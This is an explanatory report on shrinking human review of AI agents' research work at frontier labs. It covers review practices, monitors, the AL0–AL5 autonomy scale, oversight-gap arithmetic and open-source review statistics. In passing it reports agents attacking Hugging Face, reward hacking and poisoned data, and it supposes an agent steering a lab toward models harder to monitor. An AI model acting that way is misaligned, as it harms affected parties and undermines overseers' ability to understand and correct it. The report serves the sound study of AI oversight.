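# Falling human-review ratios in AI labs: lost oversight or justified efficiency

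## What human review of AI research work is

Human review of AI research work means a person examining an AI agent's work, during or after it, with the power to reject or change it. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading files, writing and running code, and continuing from the results, sometimes for hours. The companies that build the most advanced models (labs, or frontier AI companies) now use such agents to build the next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

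People inside these companies check a shrinking share of what the agents produce. This share is called the review ratio, and it is defined for a stated unit of work and a stated kind of review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats human review as a premise of much of AI governance. One example it gives is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can notice and deal with anomalies.

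### One experiment, from idea to adoption

Research and development on AI itself is usually called AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term only for work that makes AI systems more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. The wider definition fits this report better because agents do both kinds of work.

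Suppose a lab trains its models on text from the web, and somebody suspects that near-duplicate pages waste computing time and that a model trained without them would be better for the same budget. Even at this stage, a person can check whether the question is worth the computing time it will take, or whether another team answered it last year. Agents can do some of this checking too. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

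A reviewer would next check whether the experiment's design isolates the effect of the duplicates. Two small models, one trained on the raw text and one on the cleaned text, are scored on the same test. If the cleaned set is much smaller, the second model trains on each remaining page more often, and that alone could change its score. The plan may be only a page long, so a reviewer can read it quickly and catch a mistake that would waste the training runs.

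Then the agent writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person or an automated system must accept before they join the company's codebase. Someone reading the code carefully might notice that the filter also discards every page under 200 words. A test could catch this too, if someone had written one for it. Tests count as automated review, as do AI systems that check an agent's work before a person does or in place of one.

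The run itself takes days on many machines. In a task list discussed below, the research group Epoch AI treats monitoring runs as a separate kind of work, which involves watching the run, catching problems as they emerge and bringing it back to a healthy state. If the run crashes at night and the agent restarts it from the wrong saved copy, the error will appear only in the log, not in the plan or the code.

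In the analysis, the agent draws the graphs and reports a gain of two percent. A person can read the report, or check the raw results to see whether the agent left out a failed run. The last step is the decision to use the filter in the lab's next large model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "authorization" for approvals like this one, where the effects of a wrong choice would be severe or hard to reverse. Its examples include a costly training run. The paper finds that senior people still make such decisions.

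A person who signs off only the last step has reviewed one step of six. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that if the filter is faulty and nobody noticed, the fault is now inside a trained model, where it may be undetectable and fixing it means training again. So the answer to whether a human reviewed the research can differ at every stage.

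Agents entered some stages of research earlier than others. Participants in the July 2025 workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report saw most of agents' value in engineering, especially coding. By late 2026, Pistillo and colleagues could cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little of importance except set the direction.

### Four ways to review

The word "review" also covers very different amounts of attention. Chan and colleagues warn that figures from different companies may not be comparable, because one may count a quick glance as a review and another a detailed audit. Four practices are worth distinguishing.

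A reviewer can read the work in full, including the plan, every changed line and the log. For an agent's run, the full record is the transcript, which contains each command the agent issued and the result. Of the practices described here, only reading in full can find an unexpected fault in an unexpected place, provided the reader understands the material. It is also slow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the time and money spent on one outside investigation, in which the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research went through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The work on site took six days instead of the planned two, and the AI systems that helped with the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit.

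The reviewer may instead approve the work based on a summary, usually written by the agent itself or another model. In the example, the person reads "filter removes near-duplicates, gain of two percent, all tests pass" and accepts. This takes a minute and catches only what looks wrong in the summary. The summary doesn't mention the loss of the pages under 200 words, because the agent had not identified this as a problem. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems too strong for a one-line fix with good tests, but it is hard to dispute for a change to how a lab trains its models.

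A reviewer can instead read a random sample closely and infer the state of the rest. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of all pieces, and the reviewer always recognises it, then a sample of *n* pieces reveals at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault in one piece out of twenty, a sample of 100 finds it more than 99% of the time. For a fault in one piece out of a thousand, the same sample finds it less than 10% of the time, and the reviewer would need about 3,000 pieces to reach 95%. Random samples therefore measure common faults well but often miss rare ones, which is a problem if the rare ones do the damage. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that also examine only part of the work, but auditors choose important pieces rather than random ones. The people responsible must then explain the piece without AI help, and its development stops if they can't.

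The remaining practice is to examine only what a monitor flags. The monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that checks actions or transcripts and flags those that may be harmful. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes two such systems at Anthropic. One screens every action before the agent carries it out. The other analyses activity afterwards and sends what it flags to further automated review, which passes only the highest-priority cases, about fifty a week, to a person. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these reviewers often start from an AI-written summary, so this kind of review can turn into approval based on a summary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators check whether flags reach the right reviewers soon enough to prevent harm.

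Flag-based review directs limited human hours to the transcripts most likely to contain problems, but it gives no information about the transcripts the monitor didn't flag. It also tends to look for one kind of problem. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish monitoring for harmful behaviour from checking the quality of an agent's goals, plans and results, and note that the public data are mainly about monitoring. A filter that accidentally drops short pages makes the research worse, but there is no reason to expect a monitor built to catch sabotage or break-ins to flag it.

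### Autonomy and the AL0 to AL5 scale

Autonomy is how far an agent steers its own work between human instructions, regardless of how much people review that work. An agent has high autonomy and full review if it works alone for a whole day, choosing each step itself, and a person reads every line the next morning. It can also have little autonomy and almost no review, if it stops every few minutes to ask permission and the person clicks "yes" without looking.

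Pistillo and colleagues make this separation in their account of "handoff", their term for delegating AI R&D to agents. A company can hand over doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do and what to release, each to a different degree. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep permission lists, which record the actions an AI system may take and how much human approval each one needs. Under such a list, an agent could run small experiments freely for a week but still need a person's signature before a large training run.

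In practice, high autonomy and review of flagged cases often occur together. Bodkin and colleagues describe the "steps of AI adoption" set out by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. At his fourth step, hundreds to thousands of agents run, other agents start most of them, and people "monitor by exception", which means they review flagged cases. Combining this much autonomy with this kind of review is a choice about how to run a lab.

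The most widely used measure of how much AI does comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Denain, Kwon and Ho. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. To build an equivalent for AI research, Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work, writing the levels as AL0 to AL5. The table shows the duplicate-page experiment at each level. The level names follow Epoch AI's rubric, but the examples are made up.

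| Level | Name | The duplicate-page experiment at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | A researcher designs the test, writes the filter, runs both models and plots the results without AI. |
| AL1 | Marginal | She asks a chatbot for the name of a function and has it polish her write-up. |
| AL2 | Assists | A model drafts parts of the filter, which saves her an afternoon. She drives the work and reviews everything. |
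| AL3 | Collaborates | An agent writes the whole filter and the training script under her close direction. She makes the calls and joins the pieces. |
| AL4 | Leads | She asks whether duplicates are hurting the model. The agent designs, codes, runs and reports; she supervises, corrects its course and approves the report. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | An agent notices the duplicates, builds and tests the filter and puts it into the next training run. Nobody asked for it and nobody approves it. |

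The AL5 row follows Anthropic's description of that level, as Mint reports it. Soni adds in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a September 2026 Reuters report, that Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in anything it measured. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". The ratings also apply to individual tasks, so a lab has a range of levels rather than a single one.

The scale mixes autonomy with review, because some of its levels are defined partly by what the human reviews. The human "reviews everything" at AL2 and "approves outputs" at AL4. A task that moves from AL2 to AL4 may therefore stop being reviewed in full, and the rubric does not specify what replaces that review. The researcher at AL4 could approve the report after reading every line of code, or after reading only the report's first sentence. Bodkin and colleagues make the same complaint, that AL4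 does not require the person to understand what she approves.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

Review is a means to oversight. Chan and colleagues define a person or organisation as having oversight of AI R&D to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Reviewing an agent's work for errors is one way to exercise that control. Someone can have understanding or control without the other, such as a manager who could halt any experiment but has no idea what the experiments do, or a researcher who understands them perfectly but can't stop one.

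Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight actually achieved, rather than demand minus capacity, because a company may have the people and tools but still skip checks to save money or time, or out of negligence.

Suppose a team's work needs 40 hours of careful checking a week. Its members have 50 hours available for checking but use only 30, which leaves a gap of 10 hours between the checking needed and the checking done. If agents double the volume of work, and the new work is as error-prone and consequential as the old, demand rises to 80 hours. A team that still does 30 hours of checking then has a gap of 50, and even using all its capacity would leave it 30 hours short. But if the agents make fewer serious mistakes, so that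 each piece of work needs only half as much checking, demand stays at 40 hours and the gap at 10, even though each piece gets half the human attention it used to. Hours are a crude measure of oversight, which includes understanding the work. Chan and colleagues focus on changes in demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety.

Their paper describes how automation could widen or narrow the gap, and the same change often does both. Agents that take over routine coding free researchers to spend more time on oversight. But the researchers may use that time to make models more capable, which speeds up progress and raises the demand for oversight, or the company may decide it needs fewer researchers. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a colleague's, and a lab can monitor them continuously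 in a way no human employee would accept. But people who no longer write the code can lose the knowledge they would need to spot errors in it, and the results may be harder to understand.

More capable systems might make fewer mistakes than people do. They might also make more, because of limited ability, training data that an attacker has poisoned, or reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure without doing the task. Faster research also adds to the demand for review, because there are more experiments and decisions to check each week and each decision can carry higher stakes, meaning an undetected fault could do more harm. For example, a decision to build the next model matters more if that model will be a bigger jump than the last.

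Chan and colleagues don't predict which side will win. Toner and colleagues accept that researchers could in principle oversee AI contributions closely. But based on a workshop's judgement rather than measurement, they expect oversight to decline in practice, because the process would produce less that people can read and competition would leave them less time to read it.

### Two readings of a falling ratio

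On one reading, a falling review ratio means lost oversight. Agents produce more work than people can follow, so companies either approve it without proper review or have more AI systems check it, and people gradually become less able to understand the research or correct it. Pistillo and colleagues hold this view and think this could lead to people losing control of AI development altogether.

On the other reading, the fall is justified efficiency. Most agent work is routine and faults in it do little harm, so reading all of it mainly slows the research down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. The ratio then falls because people save their attention for work where a mistake would be serious, much as programmers stopped reading the machine code their compilers produce.

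## What a review ratio counts and why it falls

A review ratio is a simple fraction:

review ratio = units of work that a person reviewed ÷ all units of work that the agents produced

A review ratio depends on the unit being counted and on what counts as reviewing it. Those two choices can move the ratio from almost zero to 100%, so people need to make them before arguing about why the ratio fell.

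In a hypothetical week, a small team's agents produce ten changes to the codebase. Nine are fixes of 50 lines each, and the tenth rewrites the data pipeline in 5,550 lines. A colleague reads the nine fixes, but the team merges the rewrite unread because the tests pass. The team has reviewed 90% of its merged changes but only 450 of 6,000 lines, or 7.5%. The changes belong to four experiments, and a person read the final report on each, so the review ratio for experiments is 100%. The work took 400 agent runs, counting failed attempts and helper agents, and someone opened two of the transcripts, or 0.5%.

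All four numbers are correct, but each unit has a defect. Counting lines gives too much weight to large changes. Changing the one number that sets how fast a model learns can ruin a training run, while 5,000 lines of generated test data may do no harm. The count of merged changes depends on how agents divide the work, since they could submit the same rewrite as one change or ten. The count of transcripts depends on the tooling. If a lead agent hands parts of its task to twenty helpers, the lab gets 21 transcripts for one result. Experiments are closer to what a research manager cares about, but they are hard to count, because testing one idea at fifty settings could count as one experiment or fifty.

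Transcripts also include runs whose results nobody kept. Those runs belong in the denominator when the purpose of review is to catch break-ins, because an agent can cause damage even if its results are discarded, but not when the purpose is to judge the quality of what a lab adopted.

The ratio depends as much on the kind of review counted as on the unit. If the team counted an experiment as reviewed only when someone had read it in full, its ratio for experiments would drop from 100% to zero, because the person read four reports and none of the logs.

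### The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pistillo and colleagues give figures for two labs, both based on transcripts. Their OpenAI figure relies on the company's own account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. By their reading, OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of transcripts for review, or between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. They don't give the counts behind this range, which spans a factor of ten, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Escalation also doesn't mean that a person read the whole transcript.

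The Anthropic figure is easier to rebuild. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its monitoring data as a measure of how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene. The monitor that analyses activity afterwards flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the monitor flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. Anthropic doesn't report the total number of transcripts, but the flag rate gives a range for it:

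- At two flags per thousand, the total is 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week. Fifty reviews are then 0.0001% of the total, or one transcript in a million.
- At one flag per thousand, the total is 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million a week, and fifty reviews are 0.00005%, or one in two million.

Pistillo and colleagues get the same range and note that it covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Their summary gives a much looser bound, "less than 0.01%", which has to hold for OpenAI as well.

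Other ways of counting give very different ratios for the same company. People see 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or 0.05%. If automated review counted, Anthropic's ratio would be 100%, because its other monitor screens every action. Mint reports that the agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026 and that this monitor blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month.

The transcripts also seem to be short. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on this platform at once. If that held around the clock, they worked about 5 million agent-hours a week, or three to six minutes for each of the 50 to 100 million transcripts. The billion decisions also suggest short transcripts, with roughly two to five decisions in each. Perhaps most transcripts record small errands that one agent gives another, or perhaps the published counts cover different sets of agents. Either way, reviewing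 one in a million transcripts doesn't mean reviewing only one in a million projects. It would also be odd to expect people to review nearly every transcript, since reviewing even 1% would require people at Anthropic to open between 500,000 and a million every week.

The bigger limitation is that these figures count only safety review of agent activity and leave out review by the researcher who set the task. If she reads the agent's report, doubts one of the graphs and has the agent run the test again, she has reviewed its work, but the count of 50 doesn't include that review. Pistillo and colleagues specify "dedicated human safety review" at one point, but in their summary they write that people review less than 0.01% of "internal AI agent activity", which a reader could easily take to mean that nobody looks at the other 99.99%.

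The monitoring figures don't measure how much of this everyday checking happens, but some indirect evidence suggests that people are still involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks on their own when the task would take a person two to four hours, and 35% when it would take four to eight. A person presumably had to step in on many of the remaining tasks, which is hard to do without looking at what the agent did, though that look may have been very brief.

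Pistillo and colleagues give only one figure for each company, so their data show that the ratio is tiny but can't show whether it fell.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues have a time series, but it covers open-source projects rather than the private codebases of frontier labs. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Of the organisations, 179 are AI developers. Most of the others are larger organisations, such as Google and Apache, from which they took only the AI repositories. Their baseline is the first quarter of 2024, when their methods found no trace of coding agents. They compare it with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter contains between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes.

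A change counts as reviewed if at least one person other than the author submitted a formal review within eight weeks, even if that review was an approval without comments. The study identifies AI-written code by traces that coding agents leave, such as a signature attached to the code or an agent's own account name. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted changes had such a trace. This is a minimum because some tools leave no trace and some projects' procedures erase them, so the group with no detected AI use also contains AI-written code.

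Bodkin and colleagues group 42 accounts separately because each merged 300 or more changes in at least one quarter. They take this volume as a sign of automation, but they did not check what the changes contained or whether AI wrote them. The table adds up the monthly counts in their appendix.

| Who made the change | Merged, Jan–Mar 2024 | Reviewed by a person | Merged, Apr–Jun 2026 | Reviewed by a person |
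|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 48,039 | 77% | 99,117 | 78% |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | 0 | – | 23,935 | 70% |
| High-volume accounts | 2,367 | 49% | 21,992 | 22% |
| All | 50,406 | 76% | 145,044 | 69% |

People reviewed changes without detected AI use about as often in 2026 as in 2024. They reviewed changes with detected AI use less often than those without, and the monthly gap ranged from 1 to 18 percentage points, with a median of 8.1. The large fall in the review ratio was among high-volume accounts.

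However, the gap between AI and non-AI changes disappears when Bodkin and colleagues calculate the review rate within each repository and average those rates, giving more weight to repositories with more core contributors. The rates in the table count every change equally, so a repository with thousands of changes dominates the result.

Suppose one project has nine core contributors and merges 100 AI changes, of which people review 80. Another has a single contributor, who also merges 100 AI changes, of which people review 20. Pooling all the changes gives a review rate of 50%. Weighting each project by its number of contributors gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. In the real data for June 2026, the weighted rates are 78.1% for AI changes and 78.2% for other changes.

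So teams with many contributors don't seem to accept AI code without review more readily than human code. The pooled gap comes from repositories with many AI changes per human contributor. Both calculations are legitimate, but the pooled rate is suited to measuring how much AI code entered these projects without human review. The weighted rate is better for finding out whether working alongside AI has changed a typical contributor's reviewing habits, and on this measure it hasn't.

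The figures for high-volume accounts have a similar complication. In the full data, the share of their changes that people reviewed fell from 49% to 22%. Bodkin and colleagues repeat the analysis on the 332 repositories that were active in all four quarters. There the rate fell from about 49% in early 2024 to about 34% in early 2026, but was back at 46% by the second quarter. In the other repositories, people reviewed only about 14% of these accounts' changes in that last quarter. Most of the apparent collapse is therefore due to where these accounts were working.

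### Fewer comments per line

A review rate based on approvals can stay level while people read less. Bodkin and colleagues therefore also count the comments human reviewers attach to particular lines of code, per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. For ordinary changes, the rate was 3.96 in early 2024. By June 2026 it had fallen to 1.82 for changes without detected AI use and 1.44 for AI changes, or 46% and 36% of the early 2024 level. The rate was 0.80 for changes from high-volume accounts, but only 3 to 7% of those changes had any such comments, so this rate depends on few of them.

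The paper describes this as "suggestive of reduced attention by human reviewers". But reviewers could be giving each change as much attention as before, with the changes themselves having become longer. The appendix lists how many changes people reviewed and how many lines those changes contained, which is enough to separate the two effects.

| Per reviewed change (average) | No AI detected, Jan–Mar 2024 | No AI detected, June 2026 | AI detected, June 2026 |
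|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Changes without detected AI use became 65% longer, and reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each. If reviewers had kept writing 1.45 comments per change, the extra length alone would have lowered the rate per thousand lines from 3.96 to about 2.4. The rest of the drop, to 1.82, came from fewer comments per change. Changes with detected AI use got as many comments each as the others did and had a lower rate per line only because they were longer.

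Across all three groups combined, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments a month in June 2026 as in early 2024, but the changes they reviewed contained almost five times as much code.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a person who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves none. Automated reviewers may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out, and some feedback may have moved into the author's conversation with the agent, before a colleague sees the change. The line counts also include generated files and copies of other people's code, which nobody normally reads. If agents add more of these, the rate falls even if people review the same way as before. The non-AI group could also have changed if more of it is now AI-written code that left no trace of AI use.

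Even so, a longer change gives a reviewer more to comment on, and these longer changes drew fewer comments. Reviewers could be reading as closely as before only if the code now needed less than half as many comments per line as it did two years earlier. Some of that drop is plausible, but probably not all of it, so reviewers are very likely paying less attention to each line. It is much harder to tell from these data whether they also spend less time on each change.

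This matters because review seems to do some good when people take part in it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which McIntosh and colleagues found that participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release in three open-source projects. They also warn that stable review numbers don't prove that anyone understood the code, so they propose audits.

It is unclear how far this carries over to frontier labs. A lab pays its reviewers, can require a review before any merge, and has better automated checks than most open-source projects. It also has many more agents per person.

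### Three causes of a fall

A review ratio can fall for three reasons, and they call for different responses.

One cause of a falling ratio is that agents produce more while people review the same amount. If people at Anthropic keep reviewing 50 transcripts a week and the number of transcripts doubles, the ratio halves. There is plenty of evidence for this cause. Bodkin and colleagues followed 337 regular contributors and found that the median amount of code they submitted rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, up 105%. Spending is only an indirect measure of output, but it is hard to double it in a month without adding a great many transcripts. Adding people takes longer. OpenAI's safety and alignment work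 took up 77% more human workweeks in September than in January, and most of that is presumably research rather than review.

The ratio can also fall because the mix of work changes. Agents make it easy to do things that nobody would have bothered with before, such as an extra set of graphs or a trial run at twenty more settings. If people rarely review that kind of work and its share grows, the overall ratio falls even if the review rate for each kind of work stays the same.

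The remaining cause is that people stop reviewing work they could still review. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore. In such cases, an automated check may or may not have replaced the human review.

More output and fewer checks both lower the share of work that people review, so looking at the number of reviews as well as the ratio helps distinguish them. In the open-source data, the ratio fell from 76% in the first quarter of 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the number of changes people reviewed grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, from 38,331 to 99,503. The ratio still fell because the number of merged changes grew to 2.9 times its earlier level. Part of this growth reflects more projects and more people. The number of repositories with at least five submitted changes in the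 quarter rose from 465 to 1,152.

The ratio fell partly because high-volume accounts' share of merged changes grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in mid-2026. If people had kept reviewing changes from ordinary and high-volume accounts at the 2024 rates, this shift alone would have lowered the ratio from 76% to 73%. The other 4.5 percentage points of the fall come from lower review rates, and about 4 of those points come from high-volume accounts.

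Much of this decline reflects another change in the mix rather than fewer checks. This time the change is in which projects the high-volume accounts contribute to, since their review rate hardly changed in the repositories that were active throughout. How much of a decline is attributed to a changed mix and how much to fewer checks depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. If a lab reports only one review rate for "code", a fall in that rate could come from either.

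### The same ratio from good and bad reviewing

The open-source study has no measure of stakes. A made-up lab can show why this matters.

In year 1 the lab's agents produce 1,000 pieces of work. Of these, 400 are high-stakes, such as changes to how the lab trains its models, and people review all of them. The other 600 are low-stakes, and people review half. That makes 400 + 300 = 700 reviews, a review ratio of 70%. In year 2 the agents produce 10,000 pieces of work, of which 600 are high-stakes and 9,400 are low-stakes.

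If the lab keeps both of its review rates, the ratio is the average of the two, weighted by each kind's share of the work:

- Year 1: 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 50% = 70%
- Year 2: 0.06 × 100% + 0.94 × 50% = 53%

The ratio has fallen 17 points even though the lab hasn't loosened its standards. Even if the lab raised its review rate for low-stakes work from 50% to 60%, the ratio would still drop, to 62.4%. But keeping the old rates takes 5,300 reviews, more than seven times as many as in year 1. If the lab can manage only 1,070, it can allocate them in very different ways.

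| | Year 1 | Year 2, same rates | Year 2, all high-stakes work reviewed | Year 2, half the high-stakes work skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes items reviewed | 400 of 400 | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 | 300 of 600 |
| Low-stakes items reviewed | 300 of 600 | 4,700 of 9,400 | 470 of 9,400 | 770 of 9,400 |
| All reviews | 700 | 5,300 | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| Review ratio | 70% | 53% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

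The last two columns have the same ratio and the same number of reviews, about 50% more than in year 1. In one, a person reviewed all 600 items that could do serious damage. In the other, 300 of those items went unreviewed while the lab reviewed 300 extra low-stakes items instead. The increase in work doesn't excuse this, because 1,070 reviews were more than enough to cover all 600.

Suppose one high-stakes item in fifty contains a serious fault, and a reviewer catches half of the faults in the items she reads. In year 1, the 400 high-stakes items contained 8 serious faults, and about 4 escaped. The 600 items contain 12, of which about 6 escape if people review all the items and about 9 escape if they skip half. So even the lab that kept reviewing all its high-stakes work lets through more serious faults than before, because it has more of that work and its reviewers still catch only half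 of the faults.

A reader couldn't use the 10.7% figure to tell these two labs apart. They would need a separate review rate for high-stakes work, and some reason to trust how the lab sorts high-stakes work from low. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't include that breakdown. Anthropic does send its highest-priority flags to people, which is a kind of sorting by stakes, but the automated system chooses the fifty flags.

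## The argument that less review means lost oversight

Since the ratio alone can't settle the matter, anyone who reads a falling ratio as lost oversight has to explain how the one leads to the other. The argument has four premises:

1. Review is how people come to understand work they did not do themselves.
2. When review shrinks, people understand less of the work and become less able to step in.
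3. Nobody has shown that anything else can adequately replace human review.
4. Faults in AI research can pass into later models, so the harm accumulates.

If all four premises are true, a lab with a falling human-review ratio understands less and less of a process while its faults accumulate. Pistillo et al. and Bodkin et al. both rely on most of these premises, though neither lists them this way.

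### Handing over work, then review, then decisions

Pistillo and colleagues also explain why the ratio would keep falling. In their account, companies hand over the work to AI first, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions.

Agents already do most of the work. By November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Review is now moving to agents too. People still make most of the big decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating those soon.

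Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains this order. Speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, with 80 for the work, 15 for review and 5 for decisions. If agents took over only the review and did it 20 times faster, the project would still take about 86 hours, and the time saved may not seem worth the risk. But once agents do the work 20 times faster, the project takes 24 hours, and people spend 15 of those on review. Handing over the review as well cuts the total to just under 10 hours. This saves the same 14 hours as before, but makes the project about two and a half times as fast.

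Pistillo and colleagues write that each further step handed over yields a greater speed-up than the last. That is true if the steps take people equally long, but not in general. In this example, handing over the decisions too would roughly double the speed, which is less than the gain from handing over review. Labs still have a real incentive to hand over more. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person.

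Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition turns this incentive into pressure, because companies expect an early advantage to grow into a lasting lead. This is plausible, but the idle time shows only that agents lose working time while waiting for people, which a lab without rivals would also want to avoid. Competition gives a lab a reason to drop review that it believes is worth having, but Pistillo and colleagues do not measure how much review labs drop for that reason.

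An agent's decisions are also harder to review than its work. A person who asks an agent to make a program run faster can time the result, but if the agent chose the research question, she also needs to know why it chose that one. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an agent that steers a company towards model designs that are harder to monitor. Each experiment could be sound, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

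### Does review produce understanding?

The most relevant evidence on what review does comes from software teams, years before coding agents existed. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of their review comments. The developers reviewed mainly to find defects, but their comments were less about defects than the developers expected. Review also spread knowledge of the code through the team. The hard part was understanding the change and the reason for it, which reviewers skip when they approve quickly.

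In a 2014 study, McIntosh and colleagues estimated that low review coverage, the share of changes that anyone reviewed, went with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation in review with up to five. Participation, which is closer to a measure of how attentive reviewers are, thus had a larger association with quality than coverage, which is a review ratio. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that teams in a hurry both reviewed less and wrote worse code.

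One objection to this argument is that review was often shallow before AI. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the changes merged in early 2024 had no reviewer other than their author, even with bare approvals counted as reviews. Review of research papers is also unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If labs' own review was similar, reducing it may not lose much oversight.

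The objection is right about the quality of review, but it leaves out who wrote the code. If a person wrote it, at least that person understood it even when the review was careless, but if an agent wrote it, a careless review may mean that nobody does. So the same shallow review can now do more damage, even if reviewers are no lazier than before. The premise still holds if it means only that review is one important source of understanding. Whether review is the only source left depends on what the person directing the agent still does herself.

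### Do people lose understanding and control?

Bodkin and colleagues trace the worry about lost skills to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which discusses the operators of automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes the most skill, but an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gradually loses that skill. A researcher who sees only the week's fifty strangest transcripts could have a similar problem, because she would have to recognise abnormal behaviour without seeing much normal behaviour.

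Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this idea with a randomized experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The assistant group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17%), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

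The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and diagnose an error, and smallest on questions about reading code. This partly supports the argument, since reviewers need both skills and the one that seems to suffer most is the one they need when something is wrong. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan this breakdown in advance. Their main result also comes from people learning something new for about an hour, with an assistant much weaker than today's agents, so it does not directly show what happens to experts who stop reviewing for a year.

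How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Four participants had it write everything, pasted in the answers and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the comparison proves little. It is still the experiment's closest thing to a test of review, because the second group worked to understand code the AI had written.

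The evidence from inside the labs is mostly testimony. Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, writes in the same 2026 statement that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He adds that they increasingly depend on models even to perceive what is going on. Bodkin and colleagues also quote another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, recalling that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they have no idea why. Three people are too few to generalize from, and Selsam had a case to make because he was writing a statement about AI risk. But all three are describing their own daily work, and the change they describe is recent.

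The best reply to this argument is that people can understand work by designing and testing it, without reading every line. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to work this way. According to The Decoder, he used to type all his code himself, but AI now finishes experiments over a weekend that once took him a week to code. He still wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". A researcher who chose the question, planned the comparison and examined the results closely may understand an experiment better than a colleague who read its code.

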